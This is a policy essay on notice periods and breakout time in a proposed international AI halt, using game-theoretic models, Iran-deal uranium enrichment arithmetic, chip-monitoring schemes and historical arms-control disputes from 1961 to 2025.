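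I think the last column of the table matters most for treaty design because it shows that delay and monitoring are substitutes.

A halt with a two-month delay and cheap monitoring lasts longer than one with no delay and expensive monitoring. If monitoring costs twice the baseline, the halt can't be supported even at the start, with or without notice.

When rivals are closer together, there is less time for delay. Gan considers a follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it. It catches up 4.4 months from the start, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and no halt is possible at the baseline cost. Halving the cost makes a halt possible again by lowering the required window to 3.45 months, but a one-month notice period would use up practically all of the difference between that window and the 4.4 months.

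If the two countries have equally capable models, any secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead, so the window as defined so far is zero. Gan then asks how large a lead must be to be decisive. The halt can be supported until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes the equivalent of twelve months of full-speed progress, but it can't be supported at all if six months' worth is enough.

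Faster growth in compute has a similar effect. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the last supportable month falls from 18.9 to 10.9, the same drop that two months of delay causes. Measured rates of AI progress are therefore directly relevant to how much notice a halt can allow.

### How far to trust these dates

The dates depend heavily on numbers that Gan chose. The paper acknowledges that no evidence guides the values it assigns to survival and strategic control, and the monitoring cost is illustrative too. Some inputs matter little. If AI takes 36 months instead of 18 to get from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, the last supportable month moves only from 18.9 to 19.1. But if the leader would win 60% of the control in a race instead of half, the follower has less to gain from the halt, and the date falls to month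 2.9. The general relationship, in which delay shortens the window and a shorter window needs more monitoring, is much more robust than any of the dates.

Deterrence in this model also provides only weak safety. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to deter cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Even with the most monitoring that both countries would pay for, it would succeed about half the time. Anyone who thinks a single secret run could be catastrophic will want a much higher chance of catching it in time, which leaves less time for notice.

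The model assumes that being overtaken is decisive, which may be wrong. In Gan's main case, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the stopped leader. But the leader still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6, if it waits out the full 36-month pause and then restarts. If only finishing first matters, the follower doesn't gain much by cheating, and a notice period does little harm.

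The response to cheating is another weak point, because the threat to restart deters only if the leader would carry it out. The payoffs above assume that a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. The scenario behind the rest of the model assumes an 80% risk from racing and a 2.3% risk from a completed 36-month halt. With those figures, a leader that caught a cheat early in the pause would rather stay stopped than join a race. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, so a duty to give notice before restarting hardly matters until then. The halt can be supported only from that point until month 10.4.

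Finally, once the cheat in Gan's model has begun to advance, it can't respond to the accuser's complaint by stopping, speeding up or hiding its chips. The model therefore omits both the harm a warning can do and the main benefit of consultation, which is that it can persuade a government to shut the run down.

### What false alarms change

In Gan's model, every finding of a violation is correct. Coe and Vaynman's model allows missed violations but no false accusations. Without false accusations, a notice period can only do harm, because there is no innocent party to protect. Avenhaus and Krieger's model includes false alarms, which weaken deterrence by making honesty less rewarding.

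In one of the paper's examples, an inspection raises a false alarm a quarter of the time and misses a violation one time in sixteen. A violator gains 19 if it succeeds and loses 19 if caught, and a false alarm costs an honest operator 1. With 50 periods, the paper's formulas show that deterrence requires 33 inspections, compared with 27 without false alarms. With 120 periods, no number of inspections works. Deterrence would require about 100, but with more than 66, an honest operator expects to lose more from false alarms than a violator expects to lose from a well-timed inspection.

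A false alarm does the accused little harm if it only has to answer a letter and admit inspectors, but enormous harm if the accuser sabotages its data centre before checking. In the 50-period example, when this harm rises from 1 to 5, no number of inspections deters cheating. Giving the accused a chance to answer can therefore strengthen deterrence, because it gives honest parties more reason to stay honest.

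A rough extension of Gan's model allows this benefit to be compared with the harm from delay. Suppose that without consultation there is a probability q that a false finding sets off a race, whether or not anyone is cheating. The expected gain from the halt is then multiplied by 1 − q, and the parties will pay for correspondingly less monitoring. The window they need grows from 6.89 months to 6.89/(1 − q) months. With a two-month consultation period that prevented all such mistakes, they would instead need 8.89 months. The two windows are equal when q is about 22%, so a two-month consultation period prolongs the halt only if q is higher. The threshold is about 13% for a one-month period and a little over 2% for a five-day period.

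These break-even points overstate the case for notice periods, because they assume that talks expose every false alarm and that a real cheat gains only time from the warning. But the risk of a mistaken race could easily be far above 2% if accusers acted on every alarm. In the earlier example of 100 monitored sites, about five honest ones set off an alarm in a single round of checks.

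## How nuclear breakout time is calculated and what carries over to AI

The dates in the last section depend on rates and stakes that Gan had to assume. Nuclear inspectors have firmer numbers, because physics fixes how much work it takes to turn natural uranium into bomb material. In 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The six powers wanted limits that would keep Iran about a year away from having enough uranium for one bomb. The deal's procedures for inspections and disputes had to fit within that year.

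### The work in one bomb

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift outwards, and pipes carry the slightly enriched gas near the centre to the next machine. Thousands of centrifuges connected this way can raise the share of uranium-235 to 90%.

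The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, counts material in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, that is 25 kg of uranium-235, the amount in about 27 kg of weapons-grade uranium. The figure allows for manufacturing losses, so a skilled designer could use less.

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, or SWU. Let F be the mass of uranium fed in, P the mass of enriched product and W the mass of depleted waste, with f, p and w as the shares of uranium-235 in each. The work is

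P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (1 − 2x) ln[(1 − x)/x].

To make 27 kg of 90% uranium and leave 0.3% in the waste, a state needs about 5.9 tonnes of natural uranium and 5,200 SWU. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, uses a round 5,000. Breakout time is then

(work for one bomb − work already done on the stock) / (number of centrifuges × yearly output of each).

### A year under the deal's limits

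The deal allowed Iran to enrich with 5,060 first-generation centrifuges, called IR-1s. According to the Washington Institute, Iran's IR-1s had each been producing 0.75 to 1 SWU a year. Iran could also keep 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to no more than 3.67%, a level suitable for power reactors.

1. The 300 kg of gas contains about 203 kg of uranium. Enriching it took about 4.7 SWU per kilogram, or 950 SWU in all.
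2. That leaves about 4,050 of the 5,000 SWU for one bomb.
3. The 5,060 centrifuges produce between 3,800 and 5,060 SWU a year.
4. They therefore need between 9.6 and 12.8 months.

Reconnecting the centrifuges for higher enrichment would add some time. American officials put breakout time at 12 months, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* The estimate changes with the inputs used to calculate it.

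| Centrifuges | Stock of 3.67% gas | Months at 1 SWU each | Months at 0.75 SWU each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,060 | 300 kg | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| 5,060 | None | 11.9 | 15.8 |
| 5,060 | 1,000 kg | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| 9,000 | None | 6.7 | 8.9 |

The stock matters so much because most of the work comes early. Enriching uranium to 3.67% takes about two thirds of the work needed to reach 90%. The physicists Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser call this uranium "stored enrichment work", a phrase quoted in *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), the Foreign Policy Research Institute's critique of the one-year figure.

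Estimates from other groups are close to these. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* gives 6.8 months for 9,000 centrifuges, which scales to 12.1 months for 5,060. Its figures imply lower output per centrifuge but less work per bomb, and these differences largely cancel.

People argued more about whether Iran would keep to the calculation's assumed inputs once it had decided to cheat. Kuperman, a critic of the deal, called it "laughable" to think Iran would leave some 14,000 stored centrifuges idle during a breakout. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* agrees that Iran would use them, but says that installing and balancing thousands of centrifuges takes considerable time and that machines break if engineers rush. More advanced centrifuges would shorten the time much more. Iran's newer models produce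 an estimated 3 to 5 SWU a year, according to the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, so 5,060 of them at 4 SWU each would need about ten weeks.

### Inspecting as fast as material can change

The IAEA applies similar reasoning to every country it inspects. Its conversion times estimate how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb.

| Starting material | Conversion time |
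|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Oxides and other pure compounds of these | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months |

The estimates assume that the cheating state has already built every facility, tested the processes and made the non-nuclear parts. They leave out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the bomb.

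The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the IAEA's rule that inspectors should discover a diversion within roughly the conversion time. Longer delays may be acceptable in countries where the agency has found no sign of secret nuclear work. The agency's detection goals have traditionally been one month for fresh bomb-usable material, three months for such material in irradiated fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore visit a plutonium store much more often than a stock of reactor fuel.

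These goals include no time for a response. If inspectors find a diversion just as the conversion time ends, governments can't consult about it before the parts exist. For metal, the one-month goal is longer than the 7 to 10 days a prepared state needs to convert it. The goals can still deter a state that fears punishment afterwards.

### Eighty-nine days of procedure

The Iran deal improved on this by making breakout take much longer than the procedures. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) sets out the dispute process, and the deal's first annex sets out the rules for access to suspect sites. If Iran used every day it was allowed, a dispute over a hidden site would run as follows.

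| Step | Days allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Iran and the IAEA negotiate over access | 14 | 14 |
| The Joint Commission of all the parties advises | 7 | 21 |
| Iran carries out the advice | 3 | 24 |
| The Joint Commission considers a formal complaint | 15 | 39 |
| Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board, or both at once consider it | 15 | 54 |
| The Joint Commission considers the board's opinion | 5 | 59 |
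| The Security Council votes | 30 | 89 |

The parties could extend some of these steps, but only by consensus. An accuser could stop meeting its own commitments after day 59 if it considered the breach significant. Restoring UN sanctions took up to another 30 days.

The sanctions came back automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution within the 30 days to keep them lifted. A permanent member that wanted sanctions could therefore restore them by vetoing the resolution, and Iran's supporters on the Council couldn't prevent this by voting no. In the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, a deadlocked council orders no inspection.

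Eighty-nine days is about a quarter of the year. If inspectors had caught a breach at once, sanctions would have had about nine months to work, and governments could have prepared stronger measures in that time. The AI training run in the invented case took 90 days. If its accuser had discovered the run on the first day and followed the Iranian timetable, sanctions would have taken effect one day before the model was finished.

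### The argument over 24 days

The first three steps in the table caused the most public controversy. Critics, including members of the US Congress who had wanted inspectors to go anywhere at any time, argued that 24 days was long enough to empty a building and scrub it. The wait could also be longer, because the 24 days began when the IAEA asked for access, and the agency first had to explain its concerns to Iran and ask for clarification. Only the IAEA could start this process, as INSS, an Israeli research institute, points out, so a government with its own intelligence had to persuade the agency to act on it.

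Defenders of the deal replied that uranium is extremely hard to clean up. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories can find microscopic uranium particles on the cloths and measure how enriched they are. Uranium-235 has a half-life of 700 million years, so a delay of weeks doesn't weaken the evidence.

Both arguments seem right, but they apply to different kinds of work. A secret enrichment plant handles tonnes of gas and would probably leave particles whatever Iran did in 24 days. Designing a bomb on a computer or testing parts without nuclear material leaves no such particles. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* notes that a state can make a bomb's other components on a laboratory scale, where they are hard to detect. The critics' worry about removal was reasonable for this kind of work.

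### What the year left out

The one-year figure covered only the time needed to produce enough enriched gas for one bomb. Iran would still have had to turn the gas into metal, shape it, assemble the device and fit it to a missile. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* puts this at several months or more. The IAEA's estimate of one to three weeks for pure compounds covers only making the metal parts, and assumes the state has prepared everything else. A usable weapon would therefore have taken longer than a year, but a government couldn't safely count on the extra months, because Iran could have done some of the work in advance.

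The Arms Control Association also doubts that any state would break out to build a single untested bomb, which might fail or be shot down. Building several would take several times the material, which would give inspectors longer to notice.

Secret sites can make the real breakout time shorter than the calculated one. American intelligence agencies thought that if Iran decided to build a bomb, it would more likely use hidden plants than inspected ones. The one-year calculation covered only the declared centrifuges. A hidden plant of the same size would have halved the time, and Iran could have finished building it before the breakout period began.

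Finally, breakout time doesn't include the time governments need to notice, agree and act. The Bipartisan Policy Center treats a state that can break out in about four weeks as already having a weapons capability, presumably because nobody could be relied on to stop it in that time. By that standard, a year is a comfortable margin only if governments use it. Any months they spend arguing over whether the evidence is good enough use up part of that year, as do the 89 days.

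### A permitted level set by time

A September 2026 proposal for an AI pause was modeled on the Iran deal. Governments would cap AI at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would still need two to three years to build dangerous AI. The proposal counts an AI as dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or enables biological attacks on people.

The target is longer than Iran's because AI progress is harder to predict. Each new model helps researchers build the next one, so the last fifth of the way to danger takes less time than the fifth before it. The proposal aims for a true breakout time of at least a year, which is, by its own account, a somewhat arbitrary figure for how long slow institutions need. If a planned three years turned out to be one, it would still meet that goal. A planned one year could turn out to be four months, and the 89 days of the Iranian timetable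 would use up nearly three quarters of that time.

The two-year target for breakout time is difficult to reach from today's position because, by the proposal's estimate, fully self-improving AI is only one to two years away at the current pace. The proposal would therefore destroy the weights of some existing models and restrict chips more tightly. Destroying weights can't set developers back further than the best public models, which the proposal places six to eight months behind the leaders. At an unchanged pace, destroying weights would bring the breakout time to between 18 and 32 months. The lower end is short of two years, so tighter chip limits would have to make up the difference.

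A threshold defined by time has an advantage over a fixed cap because it adjusts when breakout time changes. If breakout time shrank because countries installed more chips, as in Gan's model, or because somebody published a more efficient training method, governments would lower the permitted level or limit the chips. But someone would have to estimate the remaining time and persuade rival governments to accept the estimate, and the proposal offers no method comparable to counting centrifuges.

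### The same sum for chips

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have used the term for longer. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defines breakout time as how long an actor would need to carry out a particular prohibited AI activity. Breakout time therefore depends on the activity, since producing advanced chips, building a secret data centre and training a model take different lengths of time. The paper lists how long breakout time needs to be as an open research question.

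In the calculation for training, FLOP replace SWU and chips replace centrifuges. The time needed is the run's total FLOP divided by the number of chips times the speed of each. Scher and colleagues use this calculation to decide how many chips an owner may keep without monitoring. Their limit is the equivalent of 16 H100s, which are widely used Nvidia AI chips. At an optimistic 10¹⁵ useful operations a second each, 16 of them would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the treaty's ban begins. The table extends the calculation to larger clusters and larger runs, assuming that the chips work together without losses.

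| H100 chips | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 12 days | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 1 day | 12 days |

Breakout time is harder to calculate for AI because, according to Scher and colleagues, nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model. With 10,000 chips, it is a day if 10²⁴ FLOP is enough and four months if it takes 10²⁶. By contrast, a significant quantity of uranium is always 25 kg. In Iran's case, uncertainty about the centrifuges' output changed the one-year estimate by at most about three months in either direction.

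Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given AI capability to a third each year. If the enrichment work needed for a bomb fell at the same rate, it would drop from 5,000 SWU to about 1,700 after one year and 560 after two, and by then 5,060 IR-1s could do it in six weeks. Because algorithms improve, their treaty also restricts research, and they worry about sudden advances. They cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind current language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

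Acceleration makes the remaining time hard to judge even if the danger level is known. Suppose a developer's research speed quadruples on the way from the permitted level to the dangerous one, rising by the same percentage with each equal step of progress. By the halfway point it has used two thirds of its time, and by 80% of the way it has used nearly 90%. An accuser that discovers the breach halfway and expects half the time to remain would have only a third. Uranium enrichment also gets easier as it goes on, with two thirds of the work done by 3.67%, but the formula gives the remaining work exactly, and AI research has no such formula.

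### Traces and copies

A training run resembles the laboratory side of a bomb programme more than enrichment. It gives off heat and draws power while it lasts, but a developer that stops the run, deletes the files and wipes the logs leaves nothing in the building comparable to the uranium particles that enrichment leaves behind. A 24-day wait for access would therefore be much more harmful at a data centre than at an enrichment plant, unless the equipment had been recording its own activity.

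Designers can build such records into chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests giving each chip a unique identifier and an activity log that inspectors can check against the owner's declarations. It compares this to the tamper-evident seals that the IAEA puts on nuclear material. Under the scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are training, and inspectors examine a random sample of chips. The sample must be large enough to catch a forbidden run within a set number of days after it ends, so inspectors might not discover the run until the model is finished and it is too late to stop the training. The scheme also guarantees detection only for runs at least twice the legal size.

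If a violator uses a fraction f of all chips, inspectors need to sample about 2.3/f chips to have a 90% chance of finding at least one used in the violation. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) applies this to a deliberately high total of 2.5 billion chips, of which a violator uses 10,000 to 100,000 for a year, and finds that inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips annually. The paper estimates that IAEA inspectors check about 140,000 items a year in nuclear inventories, so the task would be large but not unprecedented.

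A faster breach is harder to catch in time. To have the same chance of catching the violator within a month, inspectors would need a sample of that size every month, or about 5 to 50 times the IAEA's yearly number. If the world had 25 million chips instead of 2.5 billion, each of these samples would be a hundredth the size. The calculation also assumes that inspectors can sample from all chips, including any the violator has hidden.

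The nuclear calculation includes a margin because a state that has made one bomb must do another 5,000 SWU of work for the next, and the Arms Control Association thinks it would want several before it revealed itself. Copying removes this margin for AI, because a developer needs to train a model only once and can then copy the weights to other sites for almost nothing. The single-bomb assumption is therefore right for AI, although it looks unrealistic for Iran. The accuser also cannot rely on a long weaponisation stage after the training run. The developer might need time to turn its model into a military or commercial advantage, and it would need chips to run it on, but if the danger is that the model acts on its own, there may be no such delay.

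### Existing stocks, and whether to keep the chips

Iran had no bomb when it signed the deal, and it gave up all but 300 kg of its enriched uranium. An AI halt, by contrast, would start with millions of chips in use and powerful models already public. Those models store work much as low-enriched uranium does, because a developer can train them further instead of starting from nothing. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Because nobody can recall the published ones, their treaty limits further training on old models to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new ones.

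The parties could get a much longer breakout time by destroying the chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. They propose keeping the chips under monitoring instead, so that people can keep using today's AI services. They acknowledge the objection that this may leave a cheat's rivals too little time to respond, but argue that strong verification and the political will to enforce the rules should be enough.

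This choice matters more for a notice period than any detail of procedure. Sixty days is under 2% of a decade but two thirds of a 90-day training run. A cheat that had chips but no data centre would take a time between these two. Finke reports that the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months, compared with four months for the fastest large build so far.

The Iran deal let Iran keep its surplus centrifuges, but in storage under IAEA monitoring and without the pipework that connected them. This was a compromise between destroying the equipment and leaving it ready to use. The treaty by Scher and colleagues allows some restrictions that would have a similar effect on chips. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, at least with the methods of 2025. If the treaty's technical body required slow cables, a data centre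 could serve customers but would have to be rewired before it could train a large model, and inspectors on site could see the rewiring begin. The treaty also lets the council cap yearly chip production, which would keep a member from building up a stock for a rapid breakout.

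## What accused states did while others waited, and what haste cost

The Iran deal's 89 days were the time it planned for handling a dispute. In several real disputes since 1961, a government suspected a rival and waited, negotiated or attacked, and the dates show what the accused state did in the meantime. It is harder to tell whether the accused state gained because it had notice or would have done the same thing anyway.

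People remember these cases mostly because something went wrong, so the cases can't show how often waiting or haste fails. Hardly anyone writes about a suspicion that two governments clear up in a week of private letters. Long failures get more attention. For example, the United States and Russia argued from 2013 over a Russian missile that the United States said broke the INF Treaty, and they had found no remedy when the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. A famous case can still prove that a manoeuvre is possible and show which step mattered.

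### Secret preparations during the Geneva talks

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. Nobody inspected the test sites. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it did so on 1 September. American officials had learned of the announcement through intelligence channels, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, but they used the warning only to draft a statement.

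Six months later, President Kennedy said in a broadcast address, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962), that the Soviet Union had carried out more than 40 tests in two months. It had prepared for them in secret for many months, he said, while its diplomats were still negotiating. Over half the tests were meant to develop new weapons, especially more powerful ones. Fourteen had yields of a megaton or more, which brought the Soviet total of that size to 30, compared with 20 American tests before the moratorium.

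Kennedy said the tests had given Soviet laboratories enough data for two or three years of analysis, but he did not claim that they had given the Soviet Union superiority. He said the danger lay in a further series if the West stood still. He was justifying his own decision to test, so he had a motive to make the Soviet gains sound large. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who designed Soviet bombs, told Khrushchev in July 1961 that new tests would yield little technically, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. But he was speaking before the tests. An American panel that studied the results afterwards found that the Soviet Union was catching up, *Time* reported.

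The United States took almost eight months to answer with atmospheric tests of its own.

| Date | American step | Days after the first Soviet test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September 1961 | Kennedy authorises underground tests | 4 |
| 2 November 1961 | He announces preparations for atmospheric tests | 62 |
| 2 March 1962 | He authorises the atmospheric tests | 182 |
| 25 April 1962 | The first atmospheric test takes place | 236 |

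No treaty required the Americans to wait, but they took two months to order preparations for atmospheric tests and then needed nearly six months to get ready. The debate over whether to go ahead lasted until March, but it probably added little delay because the preparations continued at full speed.

The same arrangement would greatly reduce the drawback of a notice period in an AI halt. If the accuser in the earlier extension of Gan's model could prepare during its two-month wait, the month it needs to restart would add no delay, and the halt could be supported until about month 11 instead of month 7. A treaty could allow this by stating that notice delays only the measure itself.

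Kennedy also said the United States hadn't kept a test series ready because top scientists won't stay on an experiment that may never happen, and large laboratories can't remain on alert waiting for another country to cheat. His administration had studied the idea and "found it impossible of execution." AI companies might find it easier to stay ready, since they would keep their chips and many of their engineers busy serving existing models. Still, the time the American laboratories took is a reason to doubt that a leading developer that had halted work could restart within a month.

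The Soviet Union did not begin its test preparations in response to an accusation. American intelligence analysts examined its motives in a secret estimate of 7 September 1961, the State Department's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961). They thought that Soviet leaders had decided in late July to resume testing, after months of contingency work at the test sites. The military wanted tests, most urgently for missile defence, and the confrontation over Berlin added a political reason. The analysts also believed that in the spring Soviet leaders had expected the United States to resume first and take the blame.

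Khrushchev gave the Indian prime minister a similar account on 6 September, according to the Wilson Center's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961). He said Western threats over a German peace treaty had left him no choice, and complained that nobody condemned the French, who were testing too. He was defending himself to a leader who had just told him the tests were a blow to the world public, so his word alone is weak evidence. But the American analysts, who had no wish to excuse him, also considered Berlin a major reason for the tests.

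The Soviet Union would therefore probably have prepared its tests with or without the Geneva talks. The moratorium helped it by holding the United States back, and by banning explosions while leaving preparations legal and unmonitored. Kennedy concluded that the United States should never again offer "an uninspected moratorium." He still sought an agreement, and in 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

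### Three days at an Iraqi barracks

Iraq, by contrast, moved its equipment because it had learned where inspectors wanted to look. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered it to declare its nuclear material and weapons programmes. Iraq left out a large effort to enrich uranium with electromagnets. Satellite images of an army barracks in Abu Ghraib showed large discs that turned out to be parts of those magnets.

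Inspectors arrived at the barracks on 23 June 1991, but Iraqi soldiers kept them out until 26 June. By then the objects were gone. On 28 June the inspectors reached another military site, near Fallujah, and were again refused entry. This time they photographed trucks carrying the equipment away while soldiers fired into the air. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme on 7 July.

Iraq gained time here because it knew where the inspectors were going, which is the dispersal problem in its simplest form. The three days came from Iraq's refusal to honour the inspectors' right to immediate entry, not from a notice clause, since they had arrived unannounced. Cutting the notice period to zero doesn't help if the host can still block entry.

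The gain also lasted only about two weeks, because the magnets were too large to move without a convoy, and the convoy provided better evidence than the stationary magnets had. The case supports the exit monitoring in the Chemical Weapons Convention and both draft AI treaties. But Iraq had just lost a war to the states demanding entry, so it had stronger reasons to give in than the United States or China would have in a dispute over a data centre.

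### North Korea's last day of notice

In 1992 IAEA measurements suggested that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* records that in February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection, meaning access beyond its routine visits, and North Korea refused. On 12 March North Korea gave the three months' notice that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires before withdrawal.

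The other governments moved fairly quickly. On 1 April the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its inspection agreement and referred the matter to the Security Council. On 11 May the Council voted by 13 to none, with two abstentions, "to invite" North Korea to comply, as the United Nations account puts it. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, American negotiators persuaded the North Koreans to suspend it.

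During those three months, North Korea remained legally bound and the approaching date gave both sides a reason to settle, as drafters intend. But the settlement left the suspected sites closed to inspectors, and the talks continued into the next year.

In May 1994, with the talks unresolved, North Korean engineers began unloading about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor at Yongbyon. The IAEA had asked to set certain rods aside, because measuring them could show whether the engineers had secretly replaced an earlier load of fuel and extracted its plutonium. Within weeks the engineers had mixed up the rods so thoroughly that inspectors could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history.

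In October 1994 the United States and North Korea agreed to freeze the plants, and the rods stayed in storage under IAEA seals for eight years. The freeze kept North Korea from using the plutonium in the rods, but nobody could recover the lost evidence about the earlier load. An interim freeze on an AI developer has to cover records as well as the disputed activity, because the developer could otherwise stop training and still delete its logs.

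The second crisis began in October 2002, when American officials accused North Korea of having a secret uranium enrichment programme. In November the United States and its partners suspended the fuel oil they had been supplying under the 1994 deal. On 12 December North Korea announced that it was lifting the freeze, according to the Acronym Institute. By the end of the month, it had removed the IAEA's seals and told the inspectors to leave.

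North Korea declared on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty. Three months' notice would have lasted until 10 April, but North Korea claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had already served the rest in 1993. According to the Acronym Institute, the other parties did little when 10 April arrived. North Korea later said that it had finished extracting the plutonium from the 8,000 rods by the end of June, while diplomats were trying to arrange talks among several countries. American visitors found the storage pond empty in January 2004. North Korea conducted nuclear tests in 2006 and 2009 (International Peace Institute, 2010).

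A different notice period would probably not have changed this. North Korea broke the seals before it gave any notice, and reprocessing took about half a year regardless of what the treaty required. North Korea could have ignored a twelve-month notice period as easily as the shorter one. Other governments had time to act in the first half of 2003, but they had no measure that they were both willing to use and able to agree on.

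The accusation and the end of the oil deliveries probably sped North Korea up, since it unfroze the plants within weeks. It also had other reasons. As American forces moved into Iraq, the ruling party published a commentary about avoiding "the miserable fate of Iraq." The breakout needed little preparation because the rods were in a known pond under seal, and a state in that position can respond to an accusation by completing the breakout.

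A smaller lesson is that a withdrawal clause should say whether suspending a notice cancels it or only pauses the countdown. Otherwise a state can suspend its notice one day before it takes effect, return to good standing, and withdraw with one day's notice ten years later.

### Iran's uranium before and after the strikes

By June 2025 little remained of the limits described in the previous section. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018, and Iran stopped keeping its commitments in stages, starting in May 2019 and dropping the last of them in February 2021. Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants, so they could see most of the build-up that followed.

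The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025, 32.3 kg more than about four weeks earlier. The Jerusalem Post cites an IAEA yardstick that roughly 42 kg is in theory enough for one bomb if enriched further. By that measure, Iran held enough for about ten bombs and was adding enough for another about every five weeks.

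President Trump had given Iran 60 days to agree to a new deal, and Israel attacked on what he called day 61. At the pace just before the war, Iran would have added enough material for somewhat less than two bombs in 60 days. That addition mattered much less than the stock Iran already had, so the length of a deadline set that late makes little difference.

On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Iran wrote to the agency the same day that it would set up a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and install faster centrifuges in part of its Fordow plant. It had first declared the Fordow change in 2022, so the finding didn't prompt that plan, though it may have determined its timing. The agency arranged an inspection of the Isfahan plant for 13 June, but Israel began its strikes that morning and the inspection never took place.

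Also on 13 June, Iran's foreign minister wrote that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials." The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, replied that Iran must declare any transfer, but Iran made no declaration. The United States joined Israel's attacks, which ended on 24 June, and the two countries destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating.

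Israel gave no notice, and the surprise partly achieved its aims because Iran couldn't move thousands of working centrifuges in a morning. But the strikes also ended the inspections. The IAEA says it last verified the uranium enriched to 60% a few days before the war. Containers of gas are far easier to move than a centrifuge hall, and no outsider has been able to confirm where they are since. Grossi said in March 2026 that the agency believed a significant amount was in the tunnels at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). If that is right, Iran may have gained more from the inspectors' absence than from moving anything.

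A surprise attack on a data centre could likewise destroy the chips and leave the accuser knowing less about a finished model than before.

### The 30 days before sanctions returned

Negotiations over inspections went badly throughout the summer of 2025. On 30 July, the IAEA reminded Iran that a check of its highly enriched uranium was overdue under the agency's one-month detection goal. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes the draft arrangement that Iran sent on 14 August. Inspectors would have to request access to undamaged sites case by case. For the bombed sites, Iran would deliver a report up to a month after the arrangement was final. The two sides would start negotiating about cooperation at those sites only after that report, with no deadline for reaching an agreement.

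On 28 August Britain, France and Germany began the 30-day process for restoring UN sanctions. They offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran let inspectors back, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 8 September Grossi told the IAEA's board that the agency's talks with Iran had made progress (IAEA 2025), and the next day the IAEA and Iran announced an agreement on inspections. The agreement didn't get inspectors into the bombed plants. The Security Council declined to keep the sanctions lifted, and six old resolutions came back into force at the end of the month.

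Iran does not seem to have used the 30 days to produce anything. At its earlier pace it could have enriched about 36 kg to 60% in that time, but its known plants were in ruins. It could have moved or buried material, but it had already had eleven weeks without inspections to do that. The notice therefore gave it almost no new opportunity. The accusers got some cooperation under threat of sanctions but no answer about the uranium.

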